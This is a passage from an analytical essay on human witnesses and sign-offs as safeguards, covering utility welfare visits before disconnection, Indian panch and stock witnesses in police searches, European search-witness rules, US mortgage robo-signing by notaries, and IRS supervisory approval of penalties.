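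The results also conflict on whether anyone needs to be at home. Jemena found that face-to-face contact was crucial, and that it made no apparent difference whether staff left the papers at the door or in the mailbox. EnergyAustralia found only 11 per cent of people at home, yet 69 per cent of households later made contact, so at least 58 per cent did so without having met the visitor.

The two companies measured different things, which may explain much of the difference. EnergyAustralia counted calls rather than avoided disconnections. It also used its own leaflet and waited 14 days before ordering a disconnection, whereas distributors have only five days for both the visit and the disconnection. Better records would help, because one distributor does not note whether its visitors met anyone, and another has about 20,000 written comments from visits but has not matched them to the outcomes.

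The document a visitor leaves behind seems to matter in any case. The Justice and Equity Centre showed the official warning and the leaflet, which it had helped to write, to people who had faced or feared disconnection. Sixty per cent said the warning would encourage them to contact their provider, and 88 per cent said the same of the leaflet. These are survey answers rather than observed behaviour, but 74 per cent of respondents did not know that providers had to help them, so the leaflet at least gives most of them new information.

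A visit can also be unwelcome. In the same survey, 40 per cent said they would not be comfortable with one, most often because they would be embarrassed or did not want someone coming to their home. The question did not explain that the company would already have tried other ways to reach them, and some respondents imagined a much longer visit than the real one. But one woman who was visited said the worker looked at a table of her energy use and then at her, and she felt the worker was trying to shame her. Frontline workers warned that a stranger knocking at the door could frighten First Nations families or women living with violence.

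### Britain's recorded welfare visits

In Britain, a supplier has to send someone to look for reasons not to force a customer onto a prepayment meter. The rule came out of a scandal over these meters. Suppliers had almost stopped disconnecting people for debt by 2017, but that year they installed 84,000 prepayment meters under warrant, according to Ofgem. Current±'s *Customers to be compensated following investigation into forced installations of prepayment meters* reports that suppliers carried out more than 150,000 forced installations and remote switches between January 2022 and January 2023. In early 2023, after reports about the behaviour of British Gas's contractors, Ofgem asked every supplier to stop.

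The rules that took effect that November require a supplier to try to contact the customer at least ten times and make at least one "site welfare visit" before imposing prepayment. The lead visitor must wear a camera or an audio recorder, according to Ofgem's *New rules for installing involuntary prepayment meters*. The supplier must make this visit even if it intends to switch a smart meter remotely and has no technical need to go to the house.

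The visitor checks whether prepayment would be safe for the household. Ofgem's *PPM Guidance (Safe and Reasonably Practicable)* (2023) forbids prepayment where, for example, someone depends on powered medical equipment, a child is under two, or a resident is 75 or older and has no support in the house. It calls for a closer assessment where there is pregnancy, bereavement, dementia or a child of five or under. A visitor can see a stairlift or a baby, but won't know that someone has sickle cell disease unless told.

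People outside the debt recovery and installation teams must then assess the case. A welfare officer must be present at the visit or available by telephone, and decides borderline cases. The supplier keeps the camera recordings for at least five years, so an auditor can check that the visit took place and what the household said.

A visit can satisfy the rule even if nobody answers, which makes the safeguard much weaker. Once the supplier has used up its other attempts at contact, it may apply for a warrant or switch the meter remotely. It must still try to assess the household's vulnerability from any other information it has, and must write to the household to say that someone visited and what will happen next.

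Britain's experience before 2023 shows that putting a worker in the home is not enough. Installing a prepayment meter under warrant already involved a visit, and suppliers had to check that prepayment was safe. Ofgem's *Suppliers commit further £18.6million customer compensation and debt write-off* reports that a review of installations from January 2022 onwards estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of those under warrant were unsafe or impracticable. At British Gas, auditors found that prepayment was not safe in 40 of 383 sampled cases (10.4 per cent), according to Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026). That investigation covered five years at one company and included remote switches, which may explain part of the higher rate. Still, a worker who has come to fit a meter has little reason to look for a problem that would stop the job.

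The effect of the new rules is harder to judge. Forced installations fell from more than 150,000 in 13 months to none during the moratorium, but only because suppliers had stopped them altogether. After the restart, suppliers reported their forced installations and switches to Ofgem every week and submitted a sample of case files with the recordings, according to Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026). British Gas, which led the industry in warrant installations in 2017, has chosen not to resume and has done none since February 2023, according to Ofgem. The total since the restart is therefore likely to be well below its old level even if no visitor has changed a decision. A better test would be the share of welfare visits that end with the supplier backing down. The British Gas findings were published in May 2026 but concern conduct from before the rules, so they cannot show whether the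 rules work.

Ofgem's *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023) estimated that the protections could add £4 to £16 a year in bad debt for each household, though it called the estimates very uncertain. These figures cover the whole package, including the ban on installations in the most vulnerable homes, not just the home visits.

### Delay, information and discretion

Results from Ohio and New South Wales suggest that the timing of a visit matters a great deal. In Ohio, AEP's worker arrived ready to cut the power, and few customers asked for the extra hour. In New South Wales, the visitor came some days ahead, and about half of the disconnections did not happen. The companies measured different things, so the size of the gap means little. But a household that needs to borrow money or get through to a call centre can do more in three days than in one hour.

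Time alone is probably not enough, since Ohio's customers had already received at least 14 days' notice and the Australian households had also received earlier warnings. The visit seems to prompt customers to use the time they have left. One interviewee, whose power was eventually cut off, said she must have kept skipping over the warning email and that a visit or even a phone call would have helped.

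Some information can reach the company without a visit. In Catalonia, a company that wants to disconnect a household must first ask local social services whether anyone there is vulnerable, and may not go ahead if they say yes. This works even if nobody is at home, and it spares people from explaining their illness to a meter reader, but it depends on what social services know. Meter data can also show where a visit is needed. Ofgem says that during one of its investigations, the supplier OVO began welfare visits to prepayment customers who had been without supply for more than 72 hours and had not replied to its messages. OVO could see that the power was off, but it had to send someone to find out whether the customer was all right.

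Discretion varies much more from one worker to the next. An Australian woman called Angela begged the man who had come to disconnect her, and he took her word that she would pay that day. A distributor said that some crews left the power on and reported that they did not feel "safe or morally right" cutting someone off. Jodi, another interviewee, told the worker at her door that she had a complaint before the ombudsman and believed the company could not disconnect her while it was open. A visit is supposed to bring out this kind of information, but the worker left the decision to the company, which told him by phone to go ahead, and he disconnected her.

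A worker sent to remove a fuse could keep the power on by leaving without removing it, at least until the company sent someone else. A visitor's doubts would have the same effect at a home with a smart meter only if the company waited to send the remote command until the visitor reported that it was safe to proceed.

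## Independent witnesses to police searches

Indian law requires police officers who search a house to bring at least two local residents to watch. Indian lawyers call each of these witnesses a panch. A panch comes from outside the police, whereas the people who knock on doors before a disconnection usually work for the company that wants to disconnect. A panch does not decide whether the search is justified and cannot stop it. If a court later needs to establish, for example, whether drugs were really in a cupboard, it can ask the panch as well as the police.

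This only helps if the panch is independent of the police. The Bombay High Court (1951) explained that because courts attach great importance to what panchas say, panchas must be unbiased and not "in any way under the control of the police".

### From the doorstep to the witness box

India's Code of Criminal Procedure contained the rules on panchas until July 2024, when the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS) replaced the code but kept the rules. The Supreme Court judge Hima Kohli (2023) quotes the old wording in *Balwinder Singh (Binda) versus The Narcotics Control Bureau*. Before a search, the officer must call on "two or more independent and respectable inhabitants of the locality". If nobody there is available or willing, the officer may try another neighbourhood. The officer can also order someone in writing to attend, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence.

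The panchas then watch the search. The officers list what they seize and where they found it, and the panchas sign the list. Police usually write an account of the event, called a panchnama, which the panchas also sign. In a drugs case there may be a separate document for each stage, such as the suspect's consent, the search, the weighing and the sampling. Each signature is an attestation, a signed statement that certain things happened in the signer's presence.

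A panch has to go to court only if the court summons them. If they testify, they can confirm the officer's account, and the defence can ask where they were standing and what they saw. A panch who contradicts the prosecution that called them is known as a hostile witness, and the prosecutor may cross-examine them too.

A panch's signature is much weaker evidence if the panch never comes to court. In 2023, another Supreme Court judge, Abhay Oka, dealt with a raid on a Chennai hotel room in *Bothilal versus The Intelligence Officer Narcotics Control Bureau*. Officers said that they had found about five kilograms of heroin there in 2002, in front of two independent witnesses. The prosecution submitted the witnesses' signed statements but did not call either of them. India's drugs law allows a court to rely on an absent witness's statement only in certain circumstances, such as when the witness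 has died or cannot be found. The prosecution had not shown that any of these applied, so the statements were inadmissible. The Supreme Court acquitted both appellants, also because their confessions were inadmissible, an officer had taken the drug samples without a magistrate, and the prosecution had not proved that the heroin was theirs.

The rule does not cover many searches. Kohli holds that it applies to closed places such as homes, offices and shops, but not to a car stopped on an open road. Officers often bring witnesses to roadside searches anyway, presumably because an outsider's support makes a conviction more likely. They did so in both cases below.

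### The councillors who said they saw nothing

In May 2014 a police officer in the state of Chhattisgarh stopped a car and, by his account, found 47 kilograms of cannabis in the boot. A trial court sentenced one of the two people in the car, Sanjeet Kumar Singh, to ten years in prison. The officer said two local councillors had watched the search, and their signatures were on more than a dozen documents.

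In court, both councillors denied having been there. They said they had gone to the police station that day about a dispute within the Sindhi community, and that officers had asked them to sign some papers, which one of them said were blank. The trial court convicted Singh anyway, and the High Court upheld the conviction. The trial court accepted that the councillors had not supported the officer's account, but it thought his paperwork did, which is weak support because he had written it himself.

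In *Sanjeet Kumar Singh @ Munna Kumar Singh versus State of Chhattisgarh* (Ramasubramanian, 2022), the Supreme Court acquitted Singh in August 2022. The court started from the rule that a court may convict on police evidence alone, even if the independent witnesses turn hostile, but the police evidence must then be "notably trustworthy". If the prosecution says independent witnesses were present and they deny it, the court has to consider whether their denial is believable or whether someone has won them over.

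Ramasubramanian found the denial believable. The councillors could explain how their signatures came to be on the documents, and the prosecutor had not disputed that they were councillors. The officer's timetable was hard to believe. He said he had sent for the witnesses, who lived about a kilometre from the police station, at 5.10 p.m. and had left for the roadside at the same minute. One witness's notice required him to be at the roadside, seven or eight kilometres away, at 5.10 p.m. too. A lawyer asked the officer what time the witnesses had arrived, and the officer said nothing.

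The court found serious doubt about the search, but did not find that the police had planted the cannabis. The councillors' signatures could not resolve that doubt, because they would have looked the same whether the men had signed at the roadside or in the police station. A panch is supposed to vouch for what happened, whereas a notary mainly certifies who signed a document, and a court can test a panch's account only by questioning the panch. The councillors did answer questions, but no court gave their answers any weight until more than five years after Singh's conviction.

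### A witness whom the court never heard

In the Balwinder Singh case, officers of the Narcotics Control Bureau, India's federal drugs agency, set up a roadblock in Chandigarh at 1 a.m. one day in December 2005. They said they flagged down Mukesh Kumar and a man called Sonu, who were driving towards the city, and asked them to act as witnesses. At 3.15 a.m. another car stopped a little way off and two people ran from it. The officers searched the car and reported finding four kilograms of heroin. Satnam Singh was still inside and named Balwinder Singh as one of the men who had run.

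Satnam Singh's lawyers argued that Mukesh Kumar was a stock witness, someone investigators use repeatedly to support their cases. They said the agency employed him as a day labourer, and they called two people who testified that he had been a witness in another of its cases. Kumar never testified because the prosecution dropped him as hostile, and the High Court thought the defendants had won him over.

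The Supreme Court upheld Satnam Singh's conviction. According to Kohli, the evidence that Kumar was a stock witness hardly helped the defence, because the prosecution had not relied on him. Sonu had given a consistent account, and so had the officers. The defence also could not complain that Sonu failed to meet the code's standard for a search witness, because the rule did not apply on an open road. The court acquitted Balwinder Singh because the only evidence against him was two confessions made to the agency's officers, and a 2020 ruling had made such confessions inadmissible.

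The court's treatment of Kumar seems too narrow. The officers said both witnesses had been in a car that happened to come past in the middle of the night. If one of them was on the agency's payroll, this would be a remarkable coincidence and would cast doubt on Sonu and on the officers who told the story. The defence may not have had enough evidence to prove the claim, and it is a little odd that an agency employee would have turned against the agency. But the prosecution avoided the question by leaving Kumar out.

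In Singh's case from Chhattisgarh, the trial court heard both councillors, so the Supreme Court could later rely on their testimony. In Chandigarh, the prosecution chose not to call a witness, so the defence had nobody to question about how the agency had found him.

### The same names in hundreds of cases

Prem Chand, the best-known stock witness in India, sold water from refrigerated carts outside a Delhi cinema. Krishna Iyer (1980) opens the judgment in his case, *Prem Chand (Paniwala) vs Union Of India (Uoi) And Ors*, by asking, "Who will police the police?" Prem Chand told the Supreme Court that the police let him park his carts by the road and that in return he had given false testimony in as many as 3,000 cases over 25 years, or more than two a week, according to a summary on the legal database Indian Kanoon. Courts had called him a stock witness and disbelieved him, but the police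 kept using him. When he eventually refused, he said, they threatened to banish him from the area. He gave the figure of 3,000 while fighting the banishment, so it may be too high.

In September 2024, police officers in the city of Indore detained a law intern, Asad Ali Warsi, and accused him of riding his motorbike drunk and then threatening them. They named two local men, Salman Qureshi and Amir Rangrez, as witnesses. A magistrate dismissed the case after watching videos Warsi had made on his phone. Neither witness appears in the videos, and the head of the police station said the two men had arrived after the filming stopped.

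A few weeks later, Warsi saw the same two names in a client's file. *The same 2 witnesses in 165 FIRs* (Rao, 2026) describes how Warsi then searched the police's public website for first information reports (FIRs), the documents that open a criminal case in India. For one police station over one year, he found 176 FIRs in which the police had used witnesses who also appeared in other cases. Qureshi, Rangrez or both were witnesses in 165 of them. Qureshi was a witness in nine cases registered on a single day.

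The 176 reports are only those with repeated witnesses, so they do not show what share of all the station's cases involved the two men. LiveLaw's *'He Appears To Be A Rogue'* reports higher counts from a January 2026 hearing, where the Supreme Court heard that the two men had appeared in 195 and 215 cases and that the station kept using them after the court summoned its head.

Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Police's Trusty Witnesses* reports on an investigation by the newspaper Dainik Bhaskar. Between May 2022 and January 2024, a police unit in Bhopal opened 130 cases after seizing alcohol, drugs or weapons. One man was a witness in 80 of them, another in 42 and a third in 41. If each case had two witnesses, as the newspaper says, these three men filled 163 of 260 places, or about 63 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *One witness for multiple cases in Hyderabad criminal courts* reports that one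 man in Hyderabad was the panch witness in cases from three police stations.

These counts come from a lawyer and journalists who looked for places where the problem seemed bad. They show that police in some Indian cities rely on a few people as witnesses, but they don't measure how common this is across the country or how many of the searches were false. No study seems to have compared how often seizures are wrongful with and without a panch.

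### When repetition matters

Serving repeatedly as a search witness does not prove dishonesty. *Justice Aravind Kumar Outlines Principles To Address Use Of Stock Witnesses* (Anjum, 2026) reports a speech in which the Supreme Court judge said that a shopkeeper beside a police station might really see several searches. Indian courts have often taken this view. In one case on Indian Kanoon, the panch owned a coal shop near the police station and had served twice with the same officer. The court asked why anyone should disbelieve a respectable man merely because he had often done his public duty.

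Some judges have gone further and held that a person should count as a stock witness only if a court has already criticised or disbelieved them, according to a Delhi judgment on LatestLaws. This test is too strict. A court that sees one case at a time has little reason to disbelieve a plausible witness, so the same person may serve many times before anyone notices. Warsi noticed only because he happened to read a second file.

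A witness's dependence on the police may matter more than how often he has appeared. In another Indian case, a defence lawyer objected to a panch who ran the tea stall next to the police station and regularly supplied the station. Prem Chand needed the police to tolerate his carts. Neither man worked for the police, but each could lose business by saying he had seen an officer plant something.

Who chooses the witnesses also matters a great deal. Suppose that 100 adults live near a police station and five of them would sign anything. If someone drew two names at random, the chance that both came from those five would be about 0.2 per cent. An officer who wants to plant evidence and can pick the witnesses will find two of the five every time, however honest the other 95 are. Mahesh (2026), in *Stock Witnesses And Fair Criminal Process*, warns of a "self-validating exercise" in which investigators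 write the story and also choose the person who certifies it.

### Why officers reuse witnesses

Most officers who call the same man again may do so because he is convenient. Police in Bhopal said that ordinary people do not want to be witnesses, and that those who agree often back out later because of fear or pressure. Kumar described two software engineers whose stolen belongings the police had recovered. When they learned they would have to appear in court as witnesses to get their things back, they said they would rather not. A day labourer who attends a search may lose wages again each time the court postpones the trial.

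An officer who can't find a willing outsider could write down who refused and carry on. Kumar recommends this, and Indian courts can accept it, because a missing panch affects the weight of the police evidence and does not automatically exclude it. But the note gives the defence something to attack, which a stock witness usually does not. If a defendant has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a stock witness, the officer is better off being honest only if exposure would be more than 20 times as bad for them as admitting that nobody came. An acquittal many years later is unlikely to be that bad, especially if the officer has moved on by then.

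Excluding all evidence from searches without a panch could therefore backfire by giving officers a stronger reason to invent one. The penalty for inventing a witness has to be much heavier than for searching without one. Kumar wants officers who fabricate a witness to be disciplined and, in some cases, prosecuted. *'Witnesses Must Be Treated As Courts' Guests'* (Anjum, 2026) also reports a senior police officer's suggestion that judging the police by their work rather than their conviction rate would ease the pressure to secure false convictions.

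In *Anwar Hussain versus State of Madhya Pradesh and Ors* (2026), a case from Indore, the Supreme Court of India called the use of stock witnesses "anathema to a country governed by the rule of law". It removed the head of the police station from all investigative work, though it described its findings as tentative. According to Maheswari's *Stock Witnesses* (2026), a further decision followed on 19 March, and the case led to a national committee on reform.

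At the committee's meeting in September 2026, one lawyer proposed that the district magistrate choose witnesses from a register for each police station. This would take the choice away from the investigating officer, but the committee's chairman had reservations. A short register could also produce a new group of regulars. Kumar suggested using police databases to flag names that recur unusually often, so that a supervisor can ask for an explanation. He also said that nobody should sign an incomplete document, which would rule out the blank papers that the Chhattisgarh councillor described.

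### Germany, France and Russia

Section 105(2) of Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure requires outside witnesses only if neither a judge nor a prosecutor attends the search. The officers must then, "if possible", bring a municipal official or two residents of the municipality. The residents may not be police officers or other investigators who work for the prosecutor.

Under article 57 of France's Code of Criminal Procedure, the occupier should be present during a search. If that is impossible, the officer must invite the occupier to name a representative. The officer chooses two witnesses only if there is no representative, and they must come from outside the officer's administrative authority. This order of preference makes sense because a relative or friend of the suspect has no reason to help the police, though they may have a reason to lie for the suspect.

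Russia's Code of Criminal Procedure requires two attesting witnesses at a search, and the investigator chooses them. They must have no interest in the case. Article 60 excludes minors, participants in the case, their relatives, and employees of agencies with investigative powers. The witnesses may make remarks, which the investigator must enter in the record.

| Country | Who chooses the witnesses | What follows a breach |
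|---|---|---|
| India | The officer | The police evidence may carry less weight, and the court may acquit if it doubts the search |
| Germany | The officer, if no judge or prosecutor attends | The search may be unlawful, but courts do not automatically exclude the evidence |
| France | The occupier may name a representative; otherwise the officer chooses | A court can annul the search if the breach harmed the person's interests |
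| Russia | The investigator | The code makes evidence obtained in breach of its rules inadmissible |

None of these codes limits how often a person may serve. The tea seller beside the police station could probably qualify in all four countries, because the specific disqualifications cover jobs and family ties but not favours. Russia has the strictest wording on excluding evidence, but it applies only if someone can show a breach, and there may be no evidence of one when the witness cooperates with the police.

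In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that investigators could not use their ordinary search powers to search a suspect's computer secretly over the internet. The court read those powers as covering open searches with officers present, and it treated Germany's rules on witnesses as binding. In 2017 parliament created a separate power for covert online searches, which requires a court order but has no equivalent of the two resident witnesses.

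In *Murtazaliyeva v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the defence must be able to question attesting witnesses. Police in Moscow said they had found explosives in Zara Murtazaliyeva's handbag during a search at a police station. Two attesting witnesses were present. Murtazaliyeva said the police had planted the explosives, and her lawyers asked the trial court to call both witnesses. The court refused and convicted her.

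The European Court's Grand Chamber found no violation of Murtazaliyeva's right to a fair trial. It asked whether the defence had given good enough reasons for wanting to call the witnesses, whether the Russian courts had properly considered the request, and whether the refusal had made the whole trial unfair. The request failed largely because Murtazaliyeva said that the police had planted the explosives before the witnesses arrived, so they could not have seen it happen.

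This is sensible, but it leaves a gap. Police can plant something before calling the witnesses, then carry out a flawless search in front of them. The witnesses' honest, independent evidence will then help to convict an innocent person. Questioning could still reveal when the witnesses arrived and whether the bag was already open, but a defence lawyer may not know to ask about these details.

### Replacing the witness with a camera

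In 2013 Russia let investigators decide whether to replace attesting witnesses with a recording for many tasks, including crime scene inspections and most ordinary seizures. If recording was impossible, they could proceed with neither witnesses nor a recording and only had to note the reason in the written record. Searches of homes and body searches generally still required two witnesses.

India still requires panch witnesses at searches, but police must now also film them. Section 105 of the BNSS requires officers to record the search, the listing of seized items and the witnesses' signing of the list, preferably on a mobile phone. They must send the recording to a magistrate without delay. The section does not specify what happens to the evidence if they fail to do so.

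By February 2026, police in 15,899 stations were using e-Sakshya, the government's system for storing such recordings, according to Home Ministry figures that Kumar cited. The equipment is therefore widely available, but the figures do not measure how often officers record a whole search.

Police in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh said they had arrested an 18-year-old student, Sohanlal, with 2.7 kilograms of opium on an evening in August 2025. *How A 24-Year-Old Lawyer's Intervention Led The Supreme Court To Act* (Ali, 2026) reports that security camera footage showed officers taking him off a bus that morning. The High Court granted him bail in December, calling the prosecution's case "rather suspicious" and saying the police had "conveniently forgotten" that they must record searches. The force suspended six officers. The district's police chief maintained that the opium was real and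 that the officers had only made procedural mistakes. The bail ruling does not decide which account is true.

In both this case and Warsi's, the footage that damaged the police account came from a camera the investigating officers did not control. A phone in an officer's hand is more like a panch the officer has picked, because the officer decides when to start filming and where to point it. Kumar gave the example of a recording that begins when the drugs are already on the table, and warned that "a camera pointed at a ritual will only preserve the ritual". He recommended continuous, time-stamped recordings and a log of everyone who opens the file.

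A good recording has clear advantages over a panch, whether or not the camera makes officers behave better. It preserves the order of events and the exact words people used, while a witness may have to remember them years later. Bribing or frightening a witness does not change what was recorded, although someone can delete or edit the recording. The defence can also watch it many times and show it to an expert.

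But a recording cannot show what happened before it began, whereas a lawyer can question a panch who arrived with the officers. The panch may know whether one of them went into the bedroom alone, or whether the bag was already open. A panch can also look away from the table everyone else is watching, and can explain how the police selected them as a witness. Even when there is a recording, someone may still have to testify about who made it and whether it is complete.

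India's combination of witnesses and video can be stronger than either alone, because each can expose problems with the other. If the Chhattisgarh officer had recorded his search in 2014, the court could have seen whether the councillors were at the roadside. If he had started filming late, the councillors could have told the court what he left out, provided they were there.

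## Notaries and the value of a signature

A panch signs an account of what happened during a search. A notary public in the United States usually certifies much less. When someone signs a deed in front of a notary, the notary certifies that the person appeared, that the notary checked their identity and that they signed willingly. The certificate does not mean that the deed is fair or that anything in it is true. For an affidavit, which is a written statement under oath, the notary also administers the oath, but only the signer vouches for the contents.

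Notaries in France, Germany and other civil-law countries are lawyers who hold a public office, and they do much more. They usually draft the document or check someone else's draft, explain its consequences to both sides, and refuse to take part if the transaction is plainly unlawful. They therefore review the transaction as well as witness it, and in Germany a contract to sell a house is generally void without a notary. Courts treat the finished document as strong proof of what the parties declared, but the declarations may still be false. If a seller declares that the roof does not leak, the notary can certify that the seller said so, but has not inspected the roof.

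### What stands behind an American notary's signature

American notaries must turn some people away. The New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Bill 12* requires notaries to establish a signer's identity from personal knowledge or satisfactory evidence. New Jersey's *Section 52:7-10.17 Authority to refuse to perform notarial act* (2021) lets notaries refuse if they doubt that the signer is competent, is acting voluntarily or matches the photograph on the identity document. Arizona notaries can ask for further proof of identity, according to the National Notary Association's *AZ Senate Bill 1115*.

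Some states, including Texas and California, require notaries to keep a journal of who signed which document and when. Many states also require a bond, an insurer's promise to pay people harmed by the notary's misconduct. California's bond is $15,000, and an insurer that pays out can reclaim the money from the notary. Victims can sue the notary personally, and the state can take away the notary's commission.

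These rules have two weaknesses. First, New Mexico bars notaries from acting if they or their spouse are a party to the document or have a "direct beneficial interest" in it, but a bank clerk who notarises the bank's papers probably has no such interest, even though the bank pays the clerk's wages. Second, a notary's failure to follow the rules does not usually invalidate the document, as the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland 2019 SB678 Enrolled* (2019) provides. This protects a family that would otherwise lose its house because a notary forgot a step, but a company can also often rely on a badly notarised document unless someone challenges it.

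### How mortgage companies mass-produced sworn statements

In about half of American states, a lender needs a court's permission to foreclose on a home. Around 2010, courts often granted it without a trial, by summary judgment, based on an affidavit from an employee of the mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments. The employee swore that they knew from the records that the borrower was behind and how much the borrower owed. The affidavit replaced a witness whom the borrower's lawyer could have questioned.

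Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for the servicer GMAC, later renamed Ally. He described the process under oath in pretrial questioning in June 2010 (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010). Outside lawyers wrote the affidavits, including the figures, and uploaded them. Stephan's team printed them, stamped his name on them and brought them to him in folders. He compared the main figures with those on GMAC's computer system, checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign, and read nothing else. His staff then took the signed pages to one of about six notaries in the department. Each notary certified that Stephan had appeared and sworn to the contents, although he had done neither.

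Stephan said he relied on the lawyers to make sure the documents were accurate. The lawyers then gave those documents to the court as GMAC's own evidence. Stephan did not know how payments got into the computer system or how GMAC made sure its data were accurate, and his team did not check the affidavits against the system.

Stephan received about 400 documents a day, which would leave 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. He testified that a summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes. Both figures could be true, since some of the documents were simpler, but he cannot have spent that long on most of them.

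The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), which insured many of the loans, found much the same at other servicers. The figures below come from Stephan's testimony and three of the inspector general's 2012 reports: *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review*, *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* and *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review*.

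| Company | People who signed | Notaries |
|---|---|---|
| GMAC/Ally | One man signed about 400 documents a day and up to 10,000 a month | Did not see him sign, and often notarised a day later |
| Wells Fargo | Some signed up to 600 a day | Notarised up to 1,000 a day |
| Bank of America | The ten busiest signed 31,000 to 78,000 each in two years | The ten busiest notarised 14,000 to 77,000 each in two years |

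Wells Fargo had signers and notaries handle documents at different times. In a March 2008 email, a manager told signers to finish the day's documents by noon. The notaries would get them at 12.30 and had until 2 p.m. Some notaries let colleagues use their stamps, and some notarised pages that nobody had signed yet. The company gave signers the title "vice president of loan documentation", although their only duty as vice president was to sign. One signer had previously worked in a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

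One Wells Fargo manager tried having her staff read and verify the affidavits for two weeks, to show how many people the work needed. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and told her to stop. At Bank of America, a notary said he had a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour, or less than 50 seconds each. Two employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notarising and that managers had told them to carry on. Quality-control staff there mainly checked whether the name stamps were straight and legible.

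All of these notaries worked for the companies whose documents they certified. Police can pick a search witness who will not cause trouble, but a mortgage company could also set its witnesses' targets and review their performance. Pay by volume was not essential, however, as Stephan testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he or his department handled.

### What the depositions changed

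Lawyers for borrowers, not the notaries, exposed the practice, which became known as robo-signing, by questioning the people who had signed. Stephan first testified in Florida in December 2009. The June 2010 deposition came from a case in Maine, where the mortgage company Fannie Mae was trying to foreclose on Nicolle Bradbury's home. Her lawyer, Thomas Cox, got Stephan to admit that he did not know whether the affidavits he signed were true, apart from the figures. Sworn statements like these, from employees of several servicers, helped set off government investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement*.

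Even a false signature could therefore help borrowers, because it gave them a named person to question under oath, but only if their lawyers thought to do so. In Maine, the trial court had relied partly on Stephan's affidavit to find Bradbury liable before Stephan's testimony led it to withdraw that decision.

The consequences for the companies were mild at first. In *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but upheld a sanction of only $23,779.36 in legal fees and costs. That is about $3 for each of the 8,000 documents Stephan signed in a typical month. The court declined to require a finding of contempt, partly because no American court had ever made one for a bad-faith affidavit of this kind. The trial court had dismissed the foreclosure but allowed Fannie Mae to try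 again. Justice Levy dissented, pointing out that a Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC for the same practices in 2006.

It is harder to know how many foreclosures were wrong. Ally said in October 2010 that it had found no inappropriate ones so far, and many of the borrowers had probably fallen behind as claimed. HUD's inspector general checked the arithmetic in seven Bank of America affidavits and found interest errors of $16 to $470, although the unpaid principal matched the bank's insurance claim in all seven. The fault in Bradbury's case was more serious. Stephan's affidavit said that complete copies of the loan documents were attached, but an agreement that had changed the terms of the loan was missing, which a signer who checked only the figures would not notice.

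### The settlement of 2012

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Judgment* (2012) set out Bank of America's part. It lasted three and a half years and appointed an outside monitor, Joseph A. Smith Jr., to check that the bank followed a set of servicing standards. The bank did not admit the main allegations.

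Regulators tried to make signatures reliable again in a later version of these standards, which came from a similar judgment against the servicer Ocwen. Under the *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014), signers must have reviewed reliable evidence of the default and of the right to foreclose. The company must give them enough time and training, and may not pay them in ways that encourage haste. They must date their signatures and sign by hand, except in permitted electronic filings. The company must also record every notarisation by each notary it employs. If one person does not know all the required facts, the company must use separate affidavits.

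The penalties were also much larger than in Bradbury's case. A servicer could pay up to $1 million for a violation and up to $5 million for some repeat violations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Landmark $25 Billion Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*.

Even so, the standards let a signer gain "personal knowledge" by reading the company's own records. After Wells Fargo retrained its staff in late 2010, the HUD Office of Inspector General still worried that signers were checking figures against a summary on a computer screen instead of against the underlying accounts. If the summary is wrong, even a careful signer will confirm the mistake. The Ocwen standards partly address this by requiring an independent reviewer to check the account systems periodically, which a signer could not do by reviewing individual affidavits.

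### Tax penalties that need no signature

Some American tax penalties also require a signature. Under section 6751(b) of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the official who determined it, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved" it in writing. Congress added the rule in 1998 so that penalties would be imposed only where appropriate, and not as bargaining chips, according to a Senate committee report in the Federal Register. Without the rule, an examiner could threaten a penalty and offer to drop it if the taxpayer accepted a larger tax bill.

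The supervisor acts as a reviewer, but under the Internal Revenue Code's *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*, nobody has to sign for certain listed penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, or for "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means".

Courts have mostly argued about when the supervisor must sign. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out a penalty because the IRS had not shown that a supervisor approved it in time. It set the deadline at the notice of deficiency, the letter that lets a taxpayer challenge a tax bill in the Tax Court before paying. The court reasoned that approval matters only while the supervisor can still withhold it. In *Clay v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court required approval earlier, before the IRS formally tells the taxpayer about the right to an internal appeal. The earlier deadline gives an examiner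 less opportunity to bargain with a penalty that no supervisor has seen.

The Treasury chose the later deadline in its final regulations, which are still in force. KPMG's summary *Final regulations* (2024) dates them to December 2024. A supervisor may sign on the day the IRS mails the notice of deficiency, according to Mondaq's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval*. If the IRS first raises a penalty during a Tax Court case, the supervisor must approve it beforehand. If the Tax Court cannot review a penalty in advance, the supervisor must approve it before the IRS assesses it.

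Any writing that shows the supervisor's assent to a penalty is enough, including an email. The American Bar Association's tax section had asked for a digital signature with an automatic timestamp (Tax Notes, *ABA Tax Section Suggests Changes to Proposed Supervisory Approval Regs*). The Treasury replied that this might be good practice but went beyond the statute (EY, 2025). A timestamp would prove when the supervisor approved the penalty, but not whether they had looked at the case.

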